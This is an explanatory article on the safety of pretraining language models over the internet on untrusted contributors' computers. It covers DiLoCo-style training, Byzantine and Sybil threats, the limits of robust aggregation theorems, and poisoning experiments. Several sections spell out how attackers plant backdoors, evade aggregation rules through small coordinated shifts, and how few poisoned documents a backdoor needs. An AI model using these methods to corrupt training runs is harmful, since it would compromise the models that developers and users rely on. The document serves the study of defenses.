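# Safety and oversight of AI pretraining on untrusted volunteer computers

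## How pretraining over the internet works and whom it must trust

Decentralized training means training one AI model over ordinary internet links, on computers in many places owned by many independent parties. Researchers and start-ups have used it since about 2020 to pretrain language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their runs are still small. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest run used roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models of the time.

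People who lack a data center could build a large model together this way. But the organizer often neither knows nor controls the people whose computers do the work, and some of them may be careless or hostile. Several laws and proposals also regulate AI by the amount of computing used to build a model, which is harder to observe when many owners share the work. What the computers send each other affects both whether contributors can corrupt the model and whether regulators can still keep track of it.

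### Gradients, training steps and fast links

A language model consists of a list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. The parameters start out random. In 2026, a community project published CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* for people to train on their own computers. Its roughly 657 million parameters were still random, and it came with a warning not to expect coherent text yet. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which software adjusts the parameters until the model predicts ordinary text well. For a large model, this takes trillions of tokens.

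The work proceeds in steps. In one training step a computer takes a batch of text, has the model predict each token from the tokens before it, and compares the predictions with the real text. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong they were. The computer then works out, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Finally the computer moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

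θ ← θ − η · g

Here θ stands for all the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the step size. Real optimizers, such as the widely used AdamW, also keep running averages of earlier gradients and use them to set the size of each move.

The gradient has one entry for every parameter, so it is as large as the model. Its size matters when several chips train together, because they have to exchange gradients. Under data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds the whole model and computes a gradient on different text, then every copy applies the average of all the gradients. Ordinary training repeats the exchange after every step, which keeps the copies identical.

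Links inside a data center are fast enough for pretraining. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives speeds of over 500 gigabytes per second between chips in one server and over 200 gigabits per second between servers in a cluster. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is more than 3,000 times slower than the link between servers.

Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. At each step a contributor with a home connection would have to send 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each and receive as many back:

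2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

That is about 8 days per step, and 235,000 such steps take roughly 5,000 years. The computing itself would come on top.

In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a step takes 4 seconds of computing and an exchange takes 60. Chips that exchange after every step work for 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25% of the time. Exchanging only once every 500 steps raises that to more than 97%.

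### One round of DiLoCo

The difficulty with exchanging rarely is that the copies drift apart in between, and a careless way of merging them damages the model. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way of merging that works well. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. One round goes like this:

1. Every contributor copies the current shared model, θ.
2. Contributor i takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting anyone, and ends up with a changed copy, θᵢ. Douillard and colleagues settled on H = 500.
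3. The contributor sends the difference between the two, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This is the pseudo-gradient. It takes the place of a gradient but sums up all H steps.
4. The k pseudo-gradients go into a plain average: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update the shared model, and the next round starts from the result.

In the simplest version of step 5, θ ← θ − Δ, the new shared model is just the average of the k copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results from Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one:

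m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

The number α sets the step size, and β, which is below 1, sets how much of m carries over to the next round. Part of a false update therefore stays in m and keeps changing the model for several more rounds.

In the main experiment, eight groups of chips continued training a 150-million-parameter model, which reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Saving bandwidth this way probably does reduce quality somewhat, though. The models tested had at most 400 million parameters, and Epoch AI infers from later scaling experiments that going from one node to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

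### How SparseLoCo shrinks the message

DiLoCo's contributors send messages rarely, but each message is still as long as the model. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, cut down the message as well, with a method called SparseLoCo. The contributor divides its pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the few largest in each chunk, an operation known as Top-k. It rounds each of these to one of four values, which takes 2 bits (Q, for quantization, in the formulas below). Whatever it does not send goes into a buffer, e, and counts toward the next message:

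e ← βe + Δᵢ

c = Q(Top-k(e))

e ← e − c

Each contributor sends only c. The contributors then average the c's and update the shared model as before, but without outer momentum, because the buffer has much the same effect.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for a 72-billion-parameter model in which contributors kept 64 numbers from each chunk of 4,096. Each kept number needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a chunk shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a factor of 146.

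Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight contributors. In the table, the total is the message size times the number of exchanges.

| Method | Size of one message | Exchanges | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, sending 3.12% of entries | 17.2 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
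| SparseLoCo, H = 15, sending 0.78% of entries | 5.45 MB | 163 | about 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo at the 3.12% setting nearly matches ordinary training with about one nine-hundredth of the traffic. In Epoch AI's example, DiLoCo's 500 local steps would cut 5,000 years to about 11. Covenant-72B's settings, with 30 local steps and 146-fold compression, would cut it to a little over one year. These estimates are rough because they ignore the computing, the loss of quality and the need to download every other contributor's message. Still, faster connections can fix a delay of one year but not one of 5,000 years.

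The compression makes a contributor's work harder to check. An honest message depends on the buffer e, which stays on the contributor's machine and holds leftovers from many earlier rounds. A checker who repeats a single round on the same text will not get the same message unless the contributor also shares the buffer.

### Pipeline parallelism for small computers

Home computers often cannot hold the whole model, although the description so far assumes that each contributor can. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB of memory at 16 bits each, not counting the optimizer's running averages, while a good gaming card has 24 or 32 GB.

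Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each contributor only some of the model's layers, which process text in sequence. The first contributor runs the text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The last one computes the loss, and gradients then travel back along the chain so that each contributor can update its own layers. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), written for Pluralis, a company that builds such systems, points out that a single layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB. BigScience's *Petals* software already lets home users run and fine-tune large models this way, though it is not a tool for pretraining.

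The drawback is that neighbors in the chain must exchange data at every step, because none of them can compute a loss without the other layers. DiLoCo's contributors, by contrast, can train for 500 steps without communicating. Larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computing, according to earlier research cited by Epoch AI. Pluralis has also compressed the activations by up to 100 times.

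Data and pipeline parallelism can be combined. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each pipeline stage, among the machines that hold copies of the same layers. A group of small computers can then do the job of one large contributor.

### Who owns the computers

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed DiLoCo for "islands" of chips with poor connections between them. One organization can own all the islands. Large companies have their own reasons to train across several places. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers.

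Kryś and colleagues complain that policy discussions often confuse training across distant sites under one coordinating entity with training on computers that a community provides. They reserve "distributed" for the first kind, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5. They use "decentralised" for the second, such as INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect. Dong and colleagues make much the same distinction between "organizational" and "community-driven" decentralization. Since engineers also call any training on more than one chip "distributed", "multi-site training" is a clearer name for what the large companies do.

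The definition that Kryś and colleagues give also requires that no central entity coordinates the run. Taken literally, this rules out every existing case, as they more or less concede when they say that no training protocol has yet become fully decentralized. In practice, somebody writes the software, chooses the training text and decides whose updates count. For questions of trust, who owns the machines is a better test than whether anyone coordinates the run. A company that trains across its own sites has to cope with slow links and broken chips, but it need not worry much that one of its sites is submitting faked work.

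Decentralized runs also differ in who may join. In a whitelisted run, the organizer approves each contributor beforehand. Examples are INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the start-up Nous Research. Anyone with suitable hardware may join a permissionless run, and Covenant-72B is the largest example.

"Suitable hardware" can mean data-center equipment, and the word "volunteer" is often misleading. Lidin and colleagues expected each contributor to Covenant-72B to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips, and the run rewarded contributors for their work through a blockchain. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, early contributors to Prime Intellect's project could take part only by renting H100s, also data-center chips, that the company had selected. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents its network as a use for "underutilized hardware",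 which could belong to anyone. People with a spare home computer can join projects such as CrowdGPT, but they did not train the largest decentralized models.

People who donate computing gain little by pretending to compute, but people who are paid for each accepted update make money whenever a fake one gets through.

### What contributors and others could do wrong

The weak point of the DiLoCo round is the plain average in step 4. One of k contributors can shift the shared update by any amount v by adding k · v to its honest pseudo-gradient, because averaging divides that addition by k and leaves exactly v. Neither DiLoCo nor SparseLoCo defends against this, because both were designed to reduce bandwidth use.

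Researchers call a contributor Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether through malice or a fault such as an overheating chip. Contributors who do this deliberately might have four kinds of goals.

A dishonest contributor might skip the work by sending random numbers, repeating an old update, or taking 5 steps instead of 30, and still collect the full reward. It might also copy someone else's work. In Covenant-72B, contributors' messages sit in online storage whose location every participant can see, so a cheat could download another contributor's pseudo-gradient, alter it slightly and submit it. That contributor's text then counts twice in the shared model, and the copier adds nothing.

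A hostile contributor could try to stop the training by sending huge or random updates that wreck the shared model, or by dropping out at a bad moment. The damage from bad updates is easy to notice because the loss jumps, and the organizer can restore a saved copy. A contributor could instead try to plant a backdoor, which is unwanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. This is harder to notice because the model otherwise seems normal. The contributor could attempt a backdoor by data poisoning, which means training in the usual way on text that pairs the trigger with the unwanted response, or by constructing a false pseudo-gradient directly.

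These problems get worse if one party can pose as many contributors, which is called a Sybil attack. The organizer of a whitelisted run can check identities. In a permissionless run, the main obstacle is the share of computing that each false identity must appear to do. If an attacker can skip or copy work without being caught, it can run twenty identities with little more computing than one requires, and then outvote honest contributors.

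Some parties can do harm without training the model. A validator scores the contributions and decides which count. A storage host keeps the messages until others collect them (in Covenant-72B this is the internet company Cloudflare), and someone has to prepare the training text. The table lists what someone in each position could do, whether or not anyone has tried it.

| Party | Skip or copy work | Stop the training | Plant hidden behavior |
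|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor holding the whole model | Yes | Yes, with oversized or random updates | Yes, through its text or its pseudo-gradient |
| Contributor holding some layers | Yes, by passing on invented or stale results | Yes, also by leaving with the only copy of its layers | Yes, through false activations or gradients |
| Validator | Could approve updates without testing them | Yes, by rejecting honest updates | Yes, by favoring an accomplice |
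| Storage host | No | Yes, by withholding messages | Only if it can alter messages unnoticed |
| Supplier of the training text | No | Could spoil the model with useless text | Yes, by data poisoning |

The table leaves out some differences between the two kinds of contributor. A contributor with the whole model can train on any text it likes, and the organizer sees only the resulting pseudo-gradient. A contributor with only middle layers never handles the text, so to corrupt training it would have to falsify the numbers passing through those layers. It is also harder to replace. Long notes that several machines need to keep copies of the same layers, or part of the model disappears when a contributor leaves.

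Lidin and colleagues built checks into Covenant-72B against several of these dangers: copying, contributors who had fallen out of sync with the shared model, and oversized updates. Their main test measures whether an update lowers the loss on small samples of text. Random numbers should fail that test. An update that improves the model in general but also teaches it a response to one rare phrase could well pass, because the phrase will almost never appear in the samples.

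## What the mathematics of robust aggregation guarantees

A DiLoCo round takes a plain average of the contributors' updates, so a single contributor can move the result by any amount. Recruiting more honest contributors does not prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger update.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a few false updates can shift the result. These limits are mathematically proven and hold against every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, which makes them the strongest protection available. But the proofs rest on assumptions that an open training run may not meet, and they guarantee something narrower than safety.

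### Four rules

The contributors send updates x₁ to xₙ, each a list of d numbers, one per parameter. Up to f of the contributors are Byzantine, and nobody knows which.

The **coordinate-wise median** treats each parameter separately. It sorts the n values for that parameter and takes the middle one:

median(x)ⱼ = middle value of x₁ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ

The **trimmed mean** also goes parameter by parameter. It drops the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the rest:

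trimmed(x)ⱼ = (sum of the remaining values) ÷ (n − 2f)

**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates. Each update gets a score, and the one with the lowest score becomes the result:

score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to xᵢ

The bars stand for ordinary straight-line length. An update far from all the honest ones gets a high score, because the attackers are too few to supply all its neighbors. Krum discards the work of every contributor except one, which is a serious drawback in a run meant to pool computing power. MultiKrum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners clearly prefer MultiKrum, and gives the first proof that it is robust at all.

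**Centered clipping**, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result. It shortens each update's deviation from v to a length of at most τ and then averages:

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ ÷ ‖xᵢ − v‖)

A contributor can then shift the result by at most τ ÷ n in one pass, whatever it sends. BTARD, a protocol for training among strangers, uses this rule, and Covenant-72B's check on oversized updates follows a similar idea.

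### Nine contributors and one parameter

In an example with a single parameter, seven honest contributors send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0. Two attackers join them. In the first case both send −20, and in the second both send 0.7.

| Rule | Attackers send −20 | Attackers send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.67 | 0.93 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
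| Krum, f = 2 | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.8 |
| Centered clipping from v = 1.0, τ = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Every robust rule stays close to 1.0 under the crude attack, while the average drops sharply. The median shifts by only half a standard deviation of the honest values, to 0.9.

In the second attack, the attackers send the same number as one of the honest contributors, so nobody can identify them from this parameter. The median is still 0.9, as far off as before. Krum does worse than it did against −20, because the three identical values at 0.7 shorten the distances around them, which gives 0.8 the best score. The plain average is now more accurate than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. A robust rule limits the damage from severe attacks, but in mild cases it can add more error than it prevents.

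### Small shifts that add up

An error of 0.1 can add up across a language model's billions of parameters and the many rounds of a training run. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this. Earlier defenses had assumed that an attacker must send values far from the honest ones to do damage.

The attackers first compute honest updates on their own machines and use these to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter's update. They then all send μ + zσ, choosing the largest z that still looks ordinary. To control the median, they need to form a majority together with honest contributors whose values lie further from the mean in the same direction. With 24 attackers among 50 contributors, two such honest values are enough, and the normal distribution gives z = 1.75. With 10 attackers among 50, they need 16 such values, and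 the same calculation gives a z of only about 0.47.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, each behaving like the one in the example and independently of the others. A false update that shifts every parameter by 0.1, or half a standard deviation, is 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100 from the honest mean. An honest update is typically 0.2 × √1,000,000 = 200 from it, since honest contributors also differ from each other in every parameter. Krum will tend to choose the false update because it is closer to the mean than the honest ones are.

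Krum has a second weakness, whose discovery Baruch and colleagues credit to El Mhamdi and colleagues. An attacker who knows the honest mean can copy it in every parameter but one. In the same million-parameter example, the attacker could shift that parameter by nearly 200, or a thousand standard deviations, before the false update was farther from the honest updates than they were from each other. Bulyan, a rule that applies Krum and then a trimmed mean, prevents this but works only if no more than about a quarter of contributors are corrupt. The small-shift attack also defeats Bulyan.

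Repetition makes the shift larger. If the attackers push the parameter by 0.1 in the same direction for 100 rounds, the pushes add up to 10. Honest sampling noise varies in direction from round to round and mostly cancels, leaving about 0.8 after 100 rounds with seven honest contributors. In real training, though, honest gradients usually limit the drift. As the parameter moves away from the value that suits the honest text, these gradients grow and point back toward that value, and the drift stops where they balance the attackers' push.

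Baruch and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the workers and cut the accuracy of a small image classifier by 50%. They also planted backdoors without hurting accuracy on ordinary images.

### What a typical theorem proves

A theorem about training first needs a measure of how good the aggregation rule is. Write x̄ for the mean of the h honest updates and A(x) for the rule's output. Researchers call a rule robust if some fixed number κ (kappa) satisfies

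‖A(x) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/h) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

for every possible set of updates, where the sum runs over the honest ones. The squared error may be at most κ times the honest variance. In the example the honest variance is 0.04 and the median's squared error is 0.01, a ratio of 0.25. Other values could produce a worse ratio, and κ has to cover the worst.

No rule can bring κ below f ÷ (n − 2f), which is 0.4 for two attackers among nine contributors and 0.125 for 10 among 100. Bareilles and colleagues tightened the limits for Krum and MultiKrum. With 10 attackers among 100 contributors, their formulas put κ between about 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum averaging 90 updates. (Their version of Krum counts one more neighbor.) In the worst case, Krum does worse than picking one honest contributor at random, which would give a ratio of 1 on average.

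Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved a theorem of the standard kind. In their setting each contributor computes a gradient, mixes it into a running average of its own earlier gradients (local momentum), and sends the result. A server combines these with a robust rule and updates the model. The assumptions are:

- Fewer than half of the contributors are Byzantine, and the rule has a finite κ.
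- Honest gradients are right on average, and their random noise has variance at most σ².
- Honest contributors have similar data. If Fᵢ is the loss on contributor i's data and F the average loss over all honest data, then (1/h) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ − ∇F‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F‖².
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient ∇F changes gradually as the parameters change.

In the third assumption, G measures disagreement that remains even when the model is fully trained, and B measures disagreement that grows with the size of the gradient. The product κB² must also be small. Then after T steps

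average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ C · [ (D + (1 + κ)σ²) ÷ ((1 − κB²)√T) + κG² ÷ (1 − κB²) ]

where D is how far the loss starts above its minimum and C depends on the smoothness. The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second does not contain T at all, so no amount of further training removes it. It is a permanent error floor, and it is zero only if honest contributors agree perfectly or κ is zero.

Without local momentum, there is a second error floor of κσ² ÷ (1 − κB²), because attackers can also hide in the random noise of honest gradients. Local momentum prevents this by averaging each contributor's gradients over time, which reduces the noise. Averaging cannot remove real differences between contributors' data.

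Ruan and colleagues also showed that a tighter proof could not remove these floors. They constructed a training problem and an aggregation rule that meets the definition of robustness but always errs by the full allowance in the same direction. This small, consistent shift leaves training at the floor. In their experiments with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, momentum reduced the error but did not close the gap with averaging only the honest workers. When the workers' data differed, they found a gap even without attackers.

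A small ‖∇F‖² on the left side of the inequality means that training has settled, but the resulting model may still be poor. The theorem covers contributors who exchange a momentum-averaged gradient at every step, whereas DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients each cover many local steps, and SparseLoCo also compresses them. According to Ruan and colleagues, earlier work that combined compression with Byzantine robustness under the same data assumption covered only gradients without sampling noise. Applying the theorem to a run like Covenant-72B is therefore an extrapolation, even if every assumption on the list holds.

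### When honest contributors have different data

The familiar limit of one half is too optimistic once honest contributors differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that the corrupt share f/n must stay below

1 ÷ (2 + B²)

This is the breakdown point. At or above it, no algorithm of any kind can guarantee a bounded error. Below it, every algorithm still has to accept a worst-case loss of at least

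(1 ÷ 8μ) · f ÷ (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

above the minimum, where μ measures how steeply the loss curves. The table gives the breakdown point for several values of B² and the middle factor of the formula when 10 of 100 contributors are corrupt.

| B² | Corrupt share must stay below | Middle factor at 10% corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.167 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 10% | no bound exists |

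The proof uses two scenarios in which the server receives the same messages. It divides the contributors into a first group of f, a large middle group, and a last group of f. The first group's data favor a model at some point z, the last group's data strongly favor a model at 0, and the middle group's data weakly favor 0. In one scenario the last group is lying, and the best model for everyone else is partway from 0 to z. In the other the first group is lying, and the best model for everyone else is at 0. Any model the server returns is therefore wrong in at least one scenario. If B² is large enough, the middle group's data can favor 0 so weakly, and z can be so distant, that the error has no limit.

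*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) states that nobody can distinguish a Byzantine contributor from an honest one with unusual losses. Trying to do so can make the model less accurate. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten machines pictures of a single digit and reversed the labels on one machine. Each machine exchanged models only with its neighbors. On one network layout, a plain weighted average was more accurate than all five robust rules tested, because the robust rules had treated unusual honest contributions as corrupt. The attack was weak, since the corrupt machine still trained normally on its mislabeled data. A weighted average would have no defense against a machine that sent −20.

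Pretraining has an advantage here over most of the applications this theory was developed for. Much of the theory concerns federated learning, in which hospitals or phone owners train a shared model on private data that never leave their machines, and these data naturally differ between contributors. The organizer of a pretraining run can instead shuffle one large collection of text and assign every contributor a random portion, so G and B are close to zero. Attackers who train on other data do not change this, because the assumption concerns only honest contributors.

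The advantage disappears if people bring their own text, for example in their own languages. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) describes the same problem in the later stage of training, when people teach a model their preferences. A malicious update at that stage can look just like one from an honest person with uncommon values, and the paper describes this as an open problem.

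### The assumptions in an open run

The theorems assume that most updates are honest, which is their most doubtful assumption in a permissionless run. One attacker who registers 100 identities alongside 100 honest contributors (a Sybil attack) can submit half the updates, and the guarantee then no longer holds. An aggregation rule does not make identities harder to create.

Better cryptography alone does not solve this. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that computes an approximate coordinate-wise median without a central server, and reports tests with up to a million participants. The protocol assumes that fewer than a quarter of participants are corrupt, that the attacker chooses which ones before it starts, and that every participant has an authenticated identity. Authentication proves that two messages came from the same key, but not that two keys belong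 to different people, and in an open run new keys can arrive every day.

An honest majority is harder to maintain when the model is split across machines. *Agora* (2026) describes a permissionless run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. No party held the whole model. In such a system, only machines with copies of the same layers have comparable updates, so each of these groups needs its own honest majority. Suppose the 330 nodes formed 33 groups of ten. Five corrupt nodes in one group, 1.5% of the total, would be enough to void the theorem's guarantee for that group's layers. Assigning nodes to groups at random would make it harder to get five corrupt nodes into the same group, but it would not help against false activations, which pass from one stage to the next without aggregation.

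Trimmed mean and Krum also require the organizer to know f in advance. If a third attacker sends −20 in the earlier example and only two values are still trimmed at each end, one −20 survives and the result falls to −2.58. Setting f very high avoids this but discards much honest work. The organizer of a whitelisted run can at least make an informed guess, but in a permissionless run f can be as large as an attacker can afford to make it.

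The assumption about noise is less worrying but also imperfect. An honest contributor with an outdated copy of the model sends a gradient that is, on average, wrong for the current model. Organizers can reject stale updates or use larger batches to reduce σ². Unlike the assumption of an honest majority, this one can hold approximately without anyone having to trust the contributors.

### Strong robust aggregators

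In the theorem of Ruan and colleagues, σ² and G² both add up differences over all parameters, so a permitted error that is small for one parameter can be enormous for 72 billion. The median and the trimmed mean do allow such errors, because an attacker can bias every parameter a little and the total bias grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters.

Strong robust aggregators avoid adding up errors in this way. Let ε be the corrupted fraction, so ε = f/n, and measure the honest spread as the standard deviation of honest updates in whichever direction they vary most. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, compare the two classes as follows, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors:

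median, trimmed mean: bias ≤ √(εd) × honest spread

strong aggregators: bias ≤ √ε × honest spread

For a 72-billion-parameter model, √d is about 268,000.

The better bound relies on the fact that attackers must push in a common direction to move the mean. To shift it by δ, a fraction ε of the updates must lie about δ/ε from the honest mean in that direction. This adds roughly ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If the total variance there is at most a constant multiple of the honest updates' variance, δ can be at most about √ε times their standard deviation.

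The usual algorithm, called filtering, turns this argument into a procedure:

1. Find the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, average the remaining updates and stop.
3. Otherwise remove updates at random, with a higher probability the further out they lie in that direction.
4. Return to step 1.

Step 1 is difficult because the standard method builds a table of how every pair of parameters varies together, which for 72 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the direction for 10,000 parameters takes about 150 seconds on one processor core, and the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For 72 billion parameters, the same core would need more than a quadrillion years.

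Practical versions therefore cut the updates into chunks of, say, 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately. This loses the guarantee, because attackers can bias every chunk by the permitted amount. With 72 million chunks, the total bias is about 8,500 times the bias in one chunk. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HiDRA, that does this, and proved that it brings back the factor √d.

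A run with few contributors may be able to avoid the obstacle by finding the same direction from the inner products between the n updates. Computing these takes about n²d operations, the same order of computation that Choudhary and colleagues give for approximate methods. With 20 contributors and 72 billion parameters, that is about 29 trillion multiplications, which is small compared with the computation in a training round. The obstacle is therefore most serious when a run combines thousands of updates.

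### What RandEigen changes

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RandEigen, a rule that removes the obstacle for large numbers of updates too. RandEigen first compresses each update with a random projection, which approximately preserves distances between updates. The compressed length depends on the logarithm of d. With the paper's settings, an update of 72 billion numbers would shrink to about 2,500. RandEigen then finds the direction of greatest variance among the compressed updates, decides which updates to remove, and averages the remaining originals at full length. The running time is nearly proportional to n × d, which is about the time it takes to read the updates.

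RandEigen also doesn't need the threshold in step 2, which the organizer would otherwise have to estimate from updates known to be clean. It stops when the greatest variance barely changes from one pass to the next, and it limits the number of passes and removals. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this stopping rule a heuristic, although Lee and colleagues give a proof for it.

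The proved guarantee is weaker than "near-optimal", their own description, might suggest. For ε up to 1/12, the expected bias is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) × honest spread

The formula does not contain d, which is the main achievement. But the factor is about 116 when one contributor in twelve is corrupt and about 900 when one in a hundred is. It grows as the share of corrupt contributors falls, while the ideal factor, √ε, shrinks. This is probably a limitation of the proof rather than the method, since RandEigen stopped all the attacks that Lee and colleagues tried with 20% of contributors corrupt. The largest model they tested was BERT, an older language model roughly 500 times smaller than Covenant-72B.

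Choudhary and colleagues mention that the honest spread may itself depend on the number of parameters, and with few contributors it can depend on it heavily. If every parameter varied independently by 0.2 across 20 honest updates to a 72-billion-parameter model, as in the example, each update would be about 54,000 from the mean, in a direction almost at right angles to the others. The sample variance in the widest direction would then be about 0.04 × 72 billion ÷ 20, which gives a spread of 12,000 rather than 0.2. Real updates have more structure than this, so their spread could be much lower. Still, a bound without d in the formula does not ensure a small bias in a run with a few dozen contributors.

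### Distance from the honest mean

Poisoning might still be possible even if an aggregation rule avoided all these problems and kept every update close to the honest mean. Lee and colleagues warn that bounding the bias "does not imply a complete defense against all possible poisoning attacks", since an attack might need only a little bias at each step. In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) used a similar approach for a benign purpose. They added a hidden signal that stays within the bound in each round and builds up until a test can detect it in the finished model.

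A backdoor can build up especially easily in this way. Honest gradients normally counteract the drift from a small-shift attack and stop it. But if the backdoor's trigger is a phrase that never occurs in the honest text, honest training does little or nothing to directly counteract the response the attacker has attached to it.

Even an error floor of zero would not rule out a backdoor, because the theorems measure success by F, the average loss on the honest contributors' text. Two models that behave identically on all of that text but respond differently to the backdoor's trigger have the same F, so if one meets the theorems' guarantee, the other does too. A guarantee about the trigger would need a measure of the model's behavior on text that no honest contributor has.

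The mean of the honest updates can also be the wrong target. If whoever prepared the training text put poisoned passages in it to create a backdoor, honest contributors will train on them as instructed, and their updates will agree. Even a perfect aggregation rule would then reproduce the backdoor.

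## Experiments with poisoned training text

A theorem about the average loss on honest text cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears in that text. To find out how easily models acquire backdoors, researchers have trained models on poisoned text and tested them.

Poisoned text can enter a decentralized run in two ways. Someone can plant it in a dataset that the organizer later hands out, for example by posting it on websites that the dataset's makers copy. Every developer who trains on the dataset faces this risk, whether in one data center or over the internet. A contributor can also ignore the assigned text and train on poisoned text instead, which is possible only in a decentralized run. Nearly all the pretraining experiments concern text planted in datasets.

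### How much poison a backdoor needs

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage, and large models therefore seemed harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage.

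The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in all, using three random seeds per setting.

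The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

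A likely explanation is that two effects roughly cancel. Larger models train on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. But packing many of them into the same batch made the attack less efficient. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned samples, and a batch containing many of them uses them up in one step.

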